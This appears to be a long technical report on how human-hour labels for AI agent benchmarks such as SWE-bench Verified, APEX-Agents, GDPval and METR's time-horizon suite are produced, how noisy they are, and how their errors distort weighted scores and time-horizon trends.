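A model can predict story points poorly from ticket text even when teams are consistent, because the text leaves out things the team knows, such as the state of the code and who will do the work. Tawosi and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Scott and Pfahl in which a model predicted points better from facts about the developer, such as reputation and workload, than from the ticket text. If points depend on who does the work, two identical tickets can correctly get different points, and neither number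 would suit a tester as a task weight.

All these models are also trained on the teams' points and scored on how closely they match them. Shape of Code objects that this measures agreement with human estimates rather than with the time the work took. Tawosi, Moussa and Sarro found that story points were only weakly related to development time in most projects, so even perfect predictions of the points would be too.

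## Hour labels in SWE-bench Verified and APEX-Agents

Story points come from the team that will do the work, but testers who build a suite from other people's work often hire experts to estimate each task in hours. SWE-bench Verified has such labels, as does APEX-Agents, whose tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Someone later timed people on a sample of tasks from each suite. The easiest SWE-bench Verified tasks took much longer than estimated, while the APEX-Agents tasks took less time than estimated.

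### How SWE-bench Verified got its labels

SWE-bench turns issues that developers have already fixed into tasks. The agent gets the issue text and the codebase, and succeeds if its solution passes unit tests from the original fix. Some issues were too vague to solve and some tests rejected correct solutions, so OpenAI hired 93 developers with Python experience to screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Applicants had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three developers reviewed each task separately. They were not necessarily experts in the codebases, but they had time to get to know each one.

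Annotators estimated the time near the end of the questionnaire, after they had studied the original fix. OpenAI gave an example for each of the four time bins. Adding assertions to a function would take under 15 minutes, and a small change that needs a bit of thought would take 15 minutes to an hour. Rewriting much of a function or editing several files would take one to four hours. The top bin, over four hours, was for esoteric issues that need a lot of research and more than 100 changed lines. If the issue text was too vague to solve, annotators could assume that someone had clarified it. OpenAI did not mention writing tests or getting the change reviewed in the question, though a company's logged hours often include both.

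The labels were a by-product of the screening. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the screening took about 2,265 engineer hours, or roughly 27 minutes per review. By that estimate, the average review took longer than 39% of the tasks were supposed to take to solve.

For the questions about quality, OpenAI kept the most severe of the three answers. For the time labels, *SWE-smith* (2025), a project that generates training tasks for coding agents, reports that the rule was to take the majority choice, or the median if there was no majority. With three annotators this always gives the median, because when two labels match, the middle one is one of the pair. One wild guess therefore cannot push a label outside the range of the other two. If the annotators' errors were independent and normal on a log scale, the median of three would have about two thirds of one annotator's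 sigma. But all three had seen the fix, and taking the median does not remove an error they share.

Oliva and colleagues also measured agreement among OpenAI's annotators using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was below 0.25 for whether an issue was clear and 0.41 for whether its tests were adequate. They did not analyze the time labels because OpenAI had not used them to filter tasks. The low agreement on clarity is still a bad sign for the hour labels, since annotators who understand an issue differently are estimating different work.

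OpenAI used the time labels to choose among the tasks that passed the screening. It kept as many tasks labeled over an hour as possible and filled the rest of the 500 places at random. Only 45 of the 500 have such a label. About 22% of the 1,699 screened tasks, or some 377, had one, so only about 12% of the long tasks passed, compared with roughly 37% of the shorter ones. Long issues were evidently much more likely to be vague or to have unfair tests. The long issues that remain are unusually well described, and they may take less time than other issues that look equally large.

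### Turning bins into weights

A time bin must be converted to a single number before it can serve as a weight. METR gave every task in a bin the geometric mean of the bin's limits. It set the top bin's upper limit at 16 hours, and its figure for the bottom bin implies a lower limit of one minute.

| Label | Tasks | METR's figure | Share of tasks | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 | 3.9 minutes | 39% | 5% |
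| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 30 minutes | 52% | 52% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 2 hours | 8% | 34% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 8 hours | 1% | 10% |

With these weights, an agent that solves every task under an hour and no others passes 91% of tasks but has a weighted score of 57%. The effective number of tasks is about 147 out of 500. Three tasks supply a tenth of the hours, and their eight-hour figure depends on a limit that METR chose. *SWE-smith* uses a flatter scale that scores difficulty as 1, 5 or 9, so the hardest tasks count nine times as much as the easiest. METR's figure for a task of one to four hours is 31 times its figure for the easiest.

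### What has become of the benchmark

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that flawed tasks caused many of the remaining failures. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and 59.4% of them had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In one, the tests import a function named get_annotation, which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. The second reason is contamination. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue text for some tasks, which means those tasks were in its training data.

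Both problems would probably distort a weighted score more than a pass rate. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the suite, are flawed. They come from the tasks o3 struggled with, and since agents fail long tasks more often, they probably account for more than 16% of the hours. An agent can pass some of them only with prior information about what the tests require, for example from training data that included the fix. Weighting by hours would then give the most credit for memorized fixes to long tasks.

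OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later audited it too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

The time labels are still in use. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (November 2026) lists the label of each of the 40 SWE-bench Verified tasks in its experiments. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) had annotators sort issues in other programming languages into the same four bins, and used the bins to define easy, medium and hard tasks.

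### METR's check of the labels

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that METR tested the labels by paying contractors to do six of the tasks. The four labeled "under 15 minutes" took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 33 minutes. The two labeled "1 to 4 hours" took between two and three hours.

Six tasks are very few, but the pattern makes sense. The annotators estimated times for an engineer who had already spent a few hours in the codebase, but the contractors had no such preparation. Someone new to a project has to find the relevant files and get the code running whether the fix is one line or a hundred. If this takes about half an hour, a four-minute fix takes 34 minutes and moves up a bin, while a two-hour fix takes two and a half hours and stays in its bin. METR saw a similar fixed overhead in recordings of people working on its own suite.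 On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent 25% to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Adding a fixed amount of time to every task changes a weighted score, whereas multiplying every estimate by a constant does not. Adding 30 minutes to every task in SWE-bench Verified would raise the easiest bin's share of hours from 5% to 22%, and the agent that solves every task labeled under an hour would score 74% instead of 57%. If the labels leave out such time, short tasks get too little weight and weak agents look weaker than they are. Compression has the opposite effect because it overestimates short tasks.

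The same error could make progress look faster. METR calculated time horizons for six models from their published SWE-bench Verified results and the benchmark's time labels. It compared them with the horizons on its own suite, where most task lengths come from timing people.

| Model | Horizon on METR's suite | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
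| GPT-4 1106 | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 18.2 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29.0 minutes | 16.9 minutes |
| o1 | 39.2 minutes | 51.2 minutes |

From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the time horizon grew sixfold on METR's suite and about 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified. The doubling time was around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. METR thinks the hour labels may partly explain the difference. The weakest models solve mostly easy tasks, and if those tasks take longer than their labels say, the models' horizons come out too short. The strongest models' horizons depend more on the longer tasks, whose labels seem about right.

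Other causes are possible. The horizons of the two weakest models are shorter than 3.9 minutes, the lowest figure any task in the suite can have, so they are extrapolations and could easily be far off. Later models may also have seen more of the fixes in training. Six timed tasks cannot separate these effects, so the labels are only a plausible partial explanation.

### Maintainers and newcomers

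METR ran a second experiment on real work for which it knew how long the maintainers had taken. It collected five recent issues from one of its internal repositories and split one in two because it contained two separate jobs. METR then asked outside contractors to do some of the same work. Maintainers reviewed the results as they would any proposed change, scoring each 1 if they could merge it as it was, 0.75 if it needed only cosmetic changes, 0.25 if it needed small corrections first, and 0 if it was fundamentally wrong.

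| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 1 |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 6 | 0.25 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 1 |
| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 | 0.75 |

METR summarises the gap between contractor and maintainer times as 5 to 18 times. This range comes from four attempts. There are no contractor times for the other two jobs, which took maintainers 20 minutes and almost four hours. The lowest ratio, from issue 8, is an underestimate because the contractor's solution still needed corrections. The contractor on the second part of issue 9 worked on a slightly different version of the task.

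The issue texts explain some of the gap. Issue 8 is a one-sentence note that a statistical resampling step does not reweight the runs. A newcomer has to find out which code this refers to and why it matters, which a maintainer already knows. METR also reports that contractors often did not know the tools and techniques the code relied on.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted all six jobs. o1 did well on only two, the first issue and the second part of issue 9. Judging by maintainers' times, it should have solved most of them, since five took a maintainer 20 minutes or less and o1's time horizon on METR's suite was 39 minutes. Issue 11, which asked for simple comments in ten Python files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half, and no model completed it in about 30 runs. The contractors' times of 69 to 113 minutes fit these results better, although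 with so few jobs METR says only that they are consistent with its other data.

Agents are only partly like newcomers, however. The models knew the tools that puzzled the contractors but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. A newcomer's hours may therefore be a better guide to an agent's difficulty than a maintainer's hours, but still an imprecise one.

### When a label does not say whose hours it means

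Weighting tasks by newcomers' times instead of maintainers' can change an agent's score because the ratio between the two varies across tasks, by a factor of more than three in METR's data. If the four jobs in the table were a suite and an agent solved only the first issue and the second part of issue 9, it would score 29% with maintainers' times as weights and 42% with contractors' times. The scores differ mostly because issue 8, which the agent did not solve, makes up 57% of the maintainers' total and 32% of the contractors'.

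Mixing the two kinds of hours in one suite distorts the weights more. If half of the tasks had hours from a project's own tracker and the other half, which involved the same amount of work, had hours from people new to the code, the second half would carry 92% of the weight at a ratio of about 12, which is typical of METR's four pairs.

It is easy to lose track of whose time the SWE-bench Verified labels measure. Epoch AI describes them as the time for an engineer familiar with the codebase, and METR's paper says at one point that they are meant to represent a maintainer's time. But OpenAI's question allowed only a few hours of preparation, which is too little to gain a maintainer's knowledge. A tester who relies on either description might combine the labels with tracker hours as if they were the same unit.

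*Gnarly Bugs Submission Format*, a call for difficult bugs to use as tasks, avoids this with a much more exact definition. It asks for bugs that would take a decent engineer without context on the codebase at least six hours, and ideally more than 20. This engineer earns $100 to $200 an hour and knows the language and the general technology, but did not write the code and is not an expert in the faulty component. People who use this definition are at least estimating the same thing.

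Whose hours to use depends on what the score should measure. If it should measure how difficult the tasks are for agents, METR's results support using newcomers' hours. For a project's owner who wants to know how much of the team's time an agent could save, the maintainers' hours are more relevant, because a fix that takes a maintainer five minutes saves only five minutes, even if a contractor would need an hour and a half.

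### The timing study in APEX-Agents

Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI projects, built APEX-Agents from 480 tasks set in 33 invented projects, each with its own files, emails and applications. The experts who wrote a task also estimated how long it would take a professional. These estimates average 1.82 hours. Law tasks have the highest average, at 2.40 hours, followed by consulting at 1.69 and investment banking at 1.36.

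The task writers' estimates for the 96 tasks in the timing check averaged 1.70 hours, while experts who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks took an average of 1.37. *APEX-Agents* reports an overestimate of 0.45 hours, or 33%, but the two averages differ by only 0.33 hours, or 24% of the time actually taken. Subtracting 1.37 from 1.82, the average estimate for the whole benchmark, gives the published figures, but that average includes 384 tasks that nobody timed. The 24% overestimate is the fair figure because it compares estimates and times for the same tasks.

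An excess of a quarter would not affect the relative weights if it were the same for every task. The published averages do not show whether it was, and they include neither the spread of individual errors nor separate results for each profession. Differences in error between professions could affect the weights, because law tasks make up a third of the suite but 44% of its estimated hours.

APEX-Agents ranks agents by the unweighted share of attempts that pass, so the hour labels do not affect its leaderboard. Gemini 3 Flash led GPT-5.2 by 24.0% to 23.0% when the paper came out. Weighting each profession's pass rate by its estimated hours, and ignoring differences in task length within a profession, would widen the lead to 24.1% against 22.2%, since Gemini 3 Flash did better on law. If the entire overestimate came from the law tasks, the corrected lead would be less than one percentage point.

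The labels and the timings also describe slightly different work. The labels refer to real-world work, where a lawyer has to find the documents and may wait for a colleague's answer. The experts in the timing study had every file they needed in one place. The task authors could also try current agents on their tasks and revise the tasks in response. If watching the agents fail raised the authors' estimates, the labels would exceed the timings most on the tasks that agents fail.

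### GDPval's hours

GDPval, a suite of professional tasks, has hour figures for more kinds of work. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience created its 1,320 tasks from work they had done in 44 occupations, including software development (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI, which runs the project, multiplies each task's hours by the occupation's median wage to give the task a dollar value.

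These figures come from professionals who reported how long each task takes in practice, and nobody timed the work. Several others in the same occupation checked the figures and corrected errors, which can catch a slip but not a mistake that the whole occupation would make. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the times could be too high or too low. OpenAI did record how long experts took to grade a model's work for the first time, which averaged 109 minutes for the 220 public tasks.

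GDPval also has two different averages for those 220 tasks. The average is 404 minutes, or 6.7 hours, in the analysis of cost and speed, but 9.49 hours, about 41% more, in the summary table. The higher figure may average the ratings of several reviewers, whereas the lower one is based on the times the professionals reported. The two averages would give quite different totals for the hours of work an agent could deliver.

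The range of lengths is a bigger problem for weighting. In the full set, the average task is 8.63 hours, the median is 4 and the longest is 605, which is 5% of the total. Weighting by hours reduces the effective number of tasks from 1,320 to about 144, based on the published standard deviation. An error in the 605-hour figure would therefore affect a weighted score more than errors in dozens of ordinary tasks. The hours track difficulty to some extent, since models matched or beat the human expert most often on tasks of up to two hours and less often as tasks got longer.

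*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon et al., 2026) includes two expert versions of each of GDPval's 220 public tasks, one made without AI and one with it, and the time each took. The times include reading the source material and checking the result. Experts with AI took about 23% less time on average, with occupations weighted by their contribution to the economy. The paper uses the times to calculate how much value and time an AI system saves for the energy it consumes. GDPval's hour labels still need to be checked, task by task, against the times recorded without AI.

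### Why labels for short tasks can be too high

APEX-Agents estimated how long other people's work would take, so the planning fallacy was unlikely to make its estimates too low. They were too high, as outsiders' estimates were in Buehler, Griffin and Ross's experiments.

Task size probably matters too, but the studies do not separate its effect from that of whose task it is. In METR's randomised trial, developers did not clearly underestimate small jobs even when forecasting their own work. A suite's task is also unlikely to grow halfway through, as commercial work often does, because it has a fixed description, complete materials and a solution that its author has already checked.

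Short tasks also leave less room for underestimates. People who estimate in hours tend to use round figures such as half an hour, one hour or two. The lowest figure in GDPval's full set is 15 minutes, and an author is unlikely to put seven minutes on a task meant to be substantial. Authors also have a reason to choose the higher of two plausible figures when a suite advertises long tasks.

The apparent bias in SWE-bench Verified's easiest labels ran in the opposite direction because its annotators had a bin for very short fixes, which made a low answer easy to give, had just read the solution, and were estimating for someone who already knew something about the code. The contractors had none of these advantages. The APEX-Agents estimates assumed a professional's ordinary working conditions, but the people who tested them had better ones. In both checks, much of the apparent bias could therefore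 come from a mismatch between the person the label describes and the person who was timed.

The direction of label errors matters most when the labels overestimate a suite's short tasks and underestimate its long ones. In the ten-task suite from the earlier examples, agent A solves the eight shortest tasks and has a true weighted score of 29%. It would score 38% if the labels of those tasks were 24% too high, as in APEX-Agents, and the two long tasks took 20% more time than their labels, as in the review of larger software projects.

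## Estimated and timed task lengths in METR's time-horizon suite

The checks on SWE-bench Verified and APEX-Agents covered only a sample of each suite. For the suite it uses to measure time horizons, METR timed people on most of the tasks and estimated the length of the rest. An agent's time horizon is the human task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. Some tasks have both a timed and an estimated length, so METR could calculate the typical error in each and how those errors affect an agent's horizon.

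### How a task gets its length

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* took its 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST contains software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, RE-Bench contains machine learning research projects, and SWAA contains short software tasks for measuring models from before 2023.

METR asks its baseliners to finish as quickly as they can, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful baseliners' times. If one person finishes in three hours, another in twelve, and a third gives up, the length is six hours. When a task has no successful baseline, a METR researcher estimates the length, sometimes with an expert's advice. For some tasks, METR uses the completion times from its own quality tests.

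In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks by adding 73 from HCAST and removing 15. It also revised 53 tasks and gave about half of those a new human time. Tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but those with a human baseline fell from six to five. The other 26 have estimated lengths. The longest tasks matter most for the strongest agents, so those agents' horizons depend heavily on estimates.

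### From task lengths to a time horizon

Each agent typically attempts every task eight times, and METR records each attempt as a pass or a failure. It then assumes that the agent's chance of success p falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, and METR fits h and β separately for each agent. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. β is the steepness of the curve. A high β means that the agent goes quickly from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives the other figure that METR publishes:

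80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon in March 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about an hour and ten minutes. These horizons imply a quite flat curve, with a β of roughly 0.6. On this curve, Opus 4.6 would solve 91% of 15-minute tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks.

The fitted h and β are the values that make the recorded passes and failures most likely. One curve covers every task length, so results on short tasks can move the 50% horizon. On a steep curve, an agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon should almost never fail a two-minute task, so even a few such failures produce a flatter fit. METR tested this effect by changing Opus 4.6's data so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, although the changed data described a better agent, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than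 two hours.

A mistake in METR's calculation also flattened the curves. Until March 2026 the fit included a penalty on steep slopes, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

### How far off the lengths are

METR's noise analysis, also from March 2026, measured the errors in baselines and estimates separately. For baselines, it used the tasks that at least two people had completed. It assumed that each person's time equals the task's true length multiplied by lognormal noise, with the same sigma for every task. The true lengths are unknown, so it used the geometric mean of each task's times instead. The spread of the individual times gave a sigma of 0.78, which METR summarizes as 80% of single baselines falling within about a factor of three of the true length.

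METR measured the error in task-length estimates using the tasks that had both an estimate, written before anyone was timed, and at least one successful baseline. It treated the measured times as the true lengths. The standard deviation of the natural-log error (sigma) was 1.05, which puts 80% of estimates within about a factor of four of the measured time.

Timing one person is therefore better than estimating, though by less than one might expect. If 100 tasks are equally long, weighting each by one baseline is equivalent to having 54 equally weighted tasks, compared with 33 for estimates. Averaging n independent baselines divides sigma by the square root of n, so two baselines per task raise the equivalent number to 74.

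The 1.05 figure has two weaknesses. The baselines used as the true task lengths are noisy, which may make the estimates look less accurate than they are. METR could also measure the error only on tasks that someone had completed, but the estimates it still relies on are for tasks that nobody attempted or nobody finished. Researchers may well estimate those tasks less accurately, in which case the figure makes the estimates look better than they are.

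### Why noise lengthens the longest horizons

METR's model treats the noise as classical error, so the longest labels tend to be too long. To see the effect on the horizon, suppose a suite's true task lengths are lognormal, with a median of one hour and a standard deviation of 2 on the natural-log scale. About 15% of the tasks then take eight hours or more, much as in METR's suite. Suppose also that every label is an estimate with a sigma of 1.05.

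On the log scale, the share of a label's distance from one hour that is real rather than error averages

s² / (s² + sigma²) = 4 / 5.1 = 78%

where s is the spread of the true lengths. A task labelled 24 hours therefore typically takes about 12. An agent that has an even chance at 12-hour tasks will pass about half of the tasks labelled 24 hours, and the fitted curve gives it a horizon of about 24 hours. Agents with a horizon of one hour are unaffected, because labels near one hour are as likely to be too low as too high.

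The 80% horizon depends on the shorter tasks, and METR describes it as more sensitive to underestimates of long tasks than to overestimates of short ones. Some tasks with short labels take several hours, and the agent fails many of them. These failures appear at lengths where it would otherwise nearly always succeed, so the success curve flattens and drops below 80% at a shorter task length. An easy task with a long label has less effect because it adds a success at a length well beyond the 80% horizon.

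The table applies both effects to three agents whose true curves have a β of 1.

| True 50% horizon | 50% horizon with noisy labels | True 80% horizon | 80% horizon with noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 15 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 4 hours | 5.9 hours | 1 hour | 45 minutes |
| 16 hours | 34 hours | 4 hours | 4.4 hours |

Noise halves the weakest agent's 80% horizon but does not change its 50% horizon. It doubles the strongest agent's 50% horizon but barely changes its 80% horizon, because the flattening and the shift to longer lengths cancel out. The invented suite exaggerates the effect somewhat, since METR timed most of its tasks.

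### Adding noise to estimate its effect

METR cannot remove the noise from its labels, but it can add more and see what happens. This is the idea of SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". METR multiplied every label by extra random noise, using a sigma of 1.05 for estimates and 0.78/√n for tasks with n baselines. It added none to the SWAA tasks, whose baselines METR collected in a different way. It did this 200 times at each of several noise levels, refitted the curves every time, and fitted a trend to the results:

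horizon with added noise = observed horizon × exp(b × k)

Here k is the ratio of the added noise variance to the noise variance already in the labels, and b is the fitted rate. At k = 1, the labels have twice their original noise variance. Extending the trend back to k = −1 estimates the horizon with no label noise.

For Opus 4.6, SIMEX reduced the 50% horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. This implies that doubling the noise variance lengthened the horizon by about 57% on average. Individual simulations ranged from no change to a 150% increase.

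METR repeated the procedure with other curves for the relationship between task length and success.

| Curve fitted to Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon after SIMEX | Change | 80% horizon after SIMEX | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 7h 38m | −36% | 1h 16m | +9% |
| Logistic with success capped at 99.5% | 7h 4m | −37% | 1h 25m | +11% |
| Logistic with one slope for all agents | 7h 51m | −6% | 1h 30m | −6% |
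| Weibull survival curve | 6h 49m | −39% | 1h 14m | +9% |

The correction hardly changed the logistic with one slope for all agents. Noise in the longest labels cannot flatten one agent's curve when all agents share a slope, so this version gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of only about eight hours and 20 minutes before the correction. It also predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than any other curve METR tried. All four curves give similar horizons after the correction, which is some evidence that the original 12 hours was too high.

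In a simpler check, METR capped task lengths at eight hours, reasoning that several tasks probably do take at least that long. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10–15%, a smaller reduction than in the previous check. Some horizons stayed above eight hours because the fitted curve extends beyond the longest task. METR concluded that a few wildly overestimated long tasks were not responsible for the long horizons.

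The cap only corrects labels above eight hours, so a two-hour task labelled as six hours keeps its label. SIMEX covers such errors but depends on extrapolating past the data. The analysis's author at METR thought noise in the lengths might justify reducing the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. For 80% horizons, the best guess was an increase of 20%, with 0% to 50% possible. The author was less certain about this source of error than about any other in the analysis. Models before Claude Opus 4.5 were hardly affected at the 50% level. This fits the pattern in the invented suite, since their horizons were nearer the middle of METR's suite.

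The correction could also be too large, because SIMEX assumes that all of the existing error is classical. Any Berkson error does not make the longest labels too long on average.

Even a 36% reduction is small compared with the other uncertainty in Opus 4.6's horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, partly because there are few long tasks and their lengths are more often guessed. The interval does not include noise in the length labels, because METR calculates it by resampling task groups, tasks and attempts while keeping the lengths fixed.

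### What happens to failed baselines

Leaving out failed attempts makes the task lengths too short. Suppose four people attempt a task. Two finish, in 6 and 10 hours, and two give up after 12 hours. METR's length is the geometric mean of 6 and 10, or 7.7 hours. But half the group needed more than 12 hours, so the median time would be at least 10 hours.

Recorded times understate typical completion times more on longer tasks, because people fail those more often. A curve fitted to the baseliners' results puts their success rate at about 22% on the suite's longest tasks. When fewer than half succeed, the recorded times come from the fastest few. If completion times are log-normal with a sigma of 0.78 and everyone stops once 22% have finished, the geometric mean of the successful times is about 35% of the median time the whole group would need.

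That calculation assumes that everyone who failed would have finished with more time. METR dropped the failures because baseliners often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's length. If someone fails after an hour because they misread the instructions, that is little evidence of whether the task takes five hours or ten. In a note for METR, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors accepted that treating a failure after some number of hours as evidence that the task takes longer would increase the measured lengths.

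*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, found that accounting for failed attempts raised agents' horizons by 28–47%. If this also held for Opus 4.6, it would bring the SIMEX result back up to between about 9 hours 45 minutes and 11 hours 15 minutes. The two analyses make different assumptions, so combining them is crude, but the corrections are similar in size and could largely cancel out.

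Tasks that everyone failed are a separate case, because their lengths are estimates and could be off in either direction.

### How hard the baseliners tried

Measured task lengths depend on how hard baseliners try. METR asks them to work fast, but it has also played down their success rates as a measure of human ability, on the grounds that their incentives to succeed were not strong enough. The same doubt applies to their times. Baseliners with little reason to hurry take longer, which makes task lengths and agents' horizons too long. Those with little reason to persist give up on hard tasks, which leaves only the quicker people's times and makes both too short.

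A measure that compares agents directly with the baseliners is much more sensitive to this. One proposal defines an agent's horizon as the longest task on which it succeeds more often than METR's baseliners do. By this definition, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, because its fitted curve stayed above the human one for almost all task lengths. The figure fell to 36 minutes under the assumption that properly motivated people would succeed about twice as often on the longest tasks. METR's own horizon avoids this problem because it uses the baseliners' times and a fixed success rate of 50% or 80%.

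Task lengths also depend on who is timed and which average is used. According to METR's note, top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's baseliners. Using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would raise the average length by about 25%. Choices like these could change the horizons by more than a factor of 1.25, according to the note's estimate. ErnestScribbler tested a larger error and found that horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if all the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another.

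An error that changes every task length by the same factor would cancel in a weighted score but not in a time horizon. If every baseliner could have worked twice as fast, a 12-hour horizon would become six hours.

### Why the trend is surer than the level

METR has responded to doubts about its human times by saying that it set out to measure the trend, not any single model's horizon. The researcher who wrote the response admitted having no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, but stood by the finding that horizons had doubled every six to seven months over the long run.

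Errors that affect all task lengths equally don't change the doubling time, because halving every horizon leaves the number of doublings between two models the same. Errors that grow with task length do change it, but the suite's tasks range from about a second to more than 20 hours, or about 16 doublings. If the labels were correct for the shortest tasks and rose gradually to twice the true length for the longest, they would add one doubling to that range, and the doubling time would be off by less than 10%. ErnestScribbler's doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, and the horizons' confidence intervals widened by 14% when they included the uncertainty in the human times.

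The argument is weaker over short periods. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, and Opus 4.6, released about a year later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. That is 3.6 doublings, or one every 3.3 months. If the estimated lengths of the long tasks are double their true values and those of the one-hour tasks are right, the later horizon is six hours and the doubling time is 4.6 months. METR's Tom Cunningham pointed out that a systematic error in the lengths of the long tasks, most of which have no baseline, could distort the measured speedup in progress in 2025.

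METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. If so, the lengths assigned to long tasks would be too short relative to those of easy tasks, and progress would be faster than the horizons suggest. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias, which might change the doubling time, and asked METR for the data.

METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than errors in their lengths, and often puts the resulting uncertainty at a factor of two in each direction. With the larger suite in METR's January 2026 update, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while that of an early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributed the changes mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and only slightly to its new testing software.

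*How to game the METR plot* counted only six tasks between two and four hours long in the original suite, most of them cybersecurity contests. It attributes Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failure on all of them to AI companies' caution at the time about training models in hacking. If that is right, the model's time horizon partly reflected a company's safety policy, and more accurate task lengths would not have fixed that.

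Even accurate human completion times only loosely predict what an agent can do. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% horizon on the original suite, just over two hours, is an average over tasks that it mostly either always completes or always fails.

The relationship between human time and difficulty for AI also varies with task length. Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the horizons of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty still rose roughly in proportion over most of the range, but it barely rose between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier for AI models than going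 from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

One possible reason is the fixed time that people need to get started on any task, which METR had seen in recordings of its baseliners. A two-minute job and a 20-minute job could then differ in measured time mainly because of things that do not slow an agent down. Whatever the cause, doubling times calculated from short and long horizons may reflect different rates of progress. This problem would remain even if METR timed every task perfectly.

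### Longer tasks since November 2026

By early 2026 the suite had too few long tasks to measure the best agents well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours when it published a time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that METR released on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that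 take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

Some of the added work has no natural length in hours. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful. Scoring quality directly avoids timing anyone, but it cannot produce a time horizon without an estimate of how long a person would need to reach the same standard.

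The longer tasks reduce the shortage of tasks at the top of the scale, but they are also the hardest to time. METR measured its sigma of 1.05 on tasks that baseliners had completed, in a suite with no task longer than 30 hours. The error could be larger for work that takes a week or more.

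## Language models as estimators of engineer hours

Timing people gets more expensive as tasks get longer, and careful expert estimates are not cheap either, as OpenAI's screening of SWE-bench tasks showed. A language model can estimate the hours for every ticket in a tracker, including the many with neither story points nor logged hours, for the cost of running the model. Epoch AI used this method to get estimates for 7,524 pull requests.

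Model estimates are also easy to repeat. The tester writes down whose hours the figure should describe, gives the same instructions for every task and reuses them when the suite grows. Human annotators get replaced, and some estimate high on everything. The advantage disappears if the tester switches models partway through, because different models' estimates differ in scale, as those of Epoch AI's three models did. If one model's figures were always 2.5 times another's and each model labelled half of a suite, the first model's half would carry 71% of the weight.

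### Model estimates and tracked time

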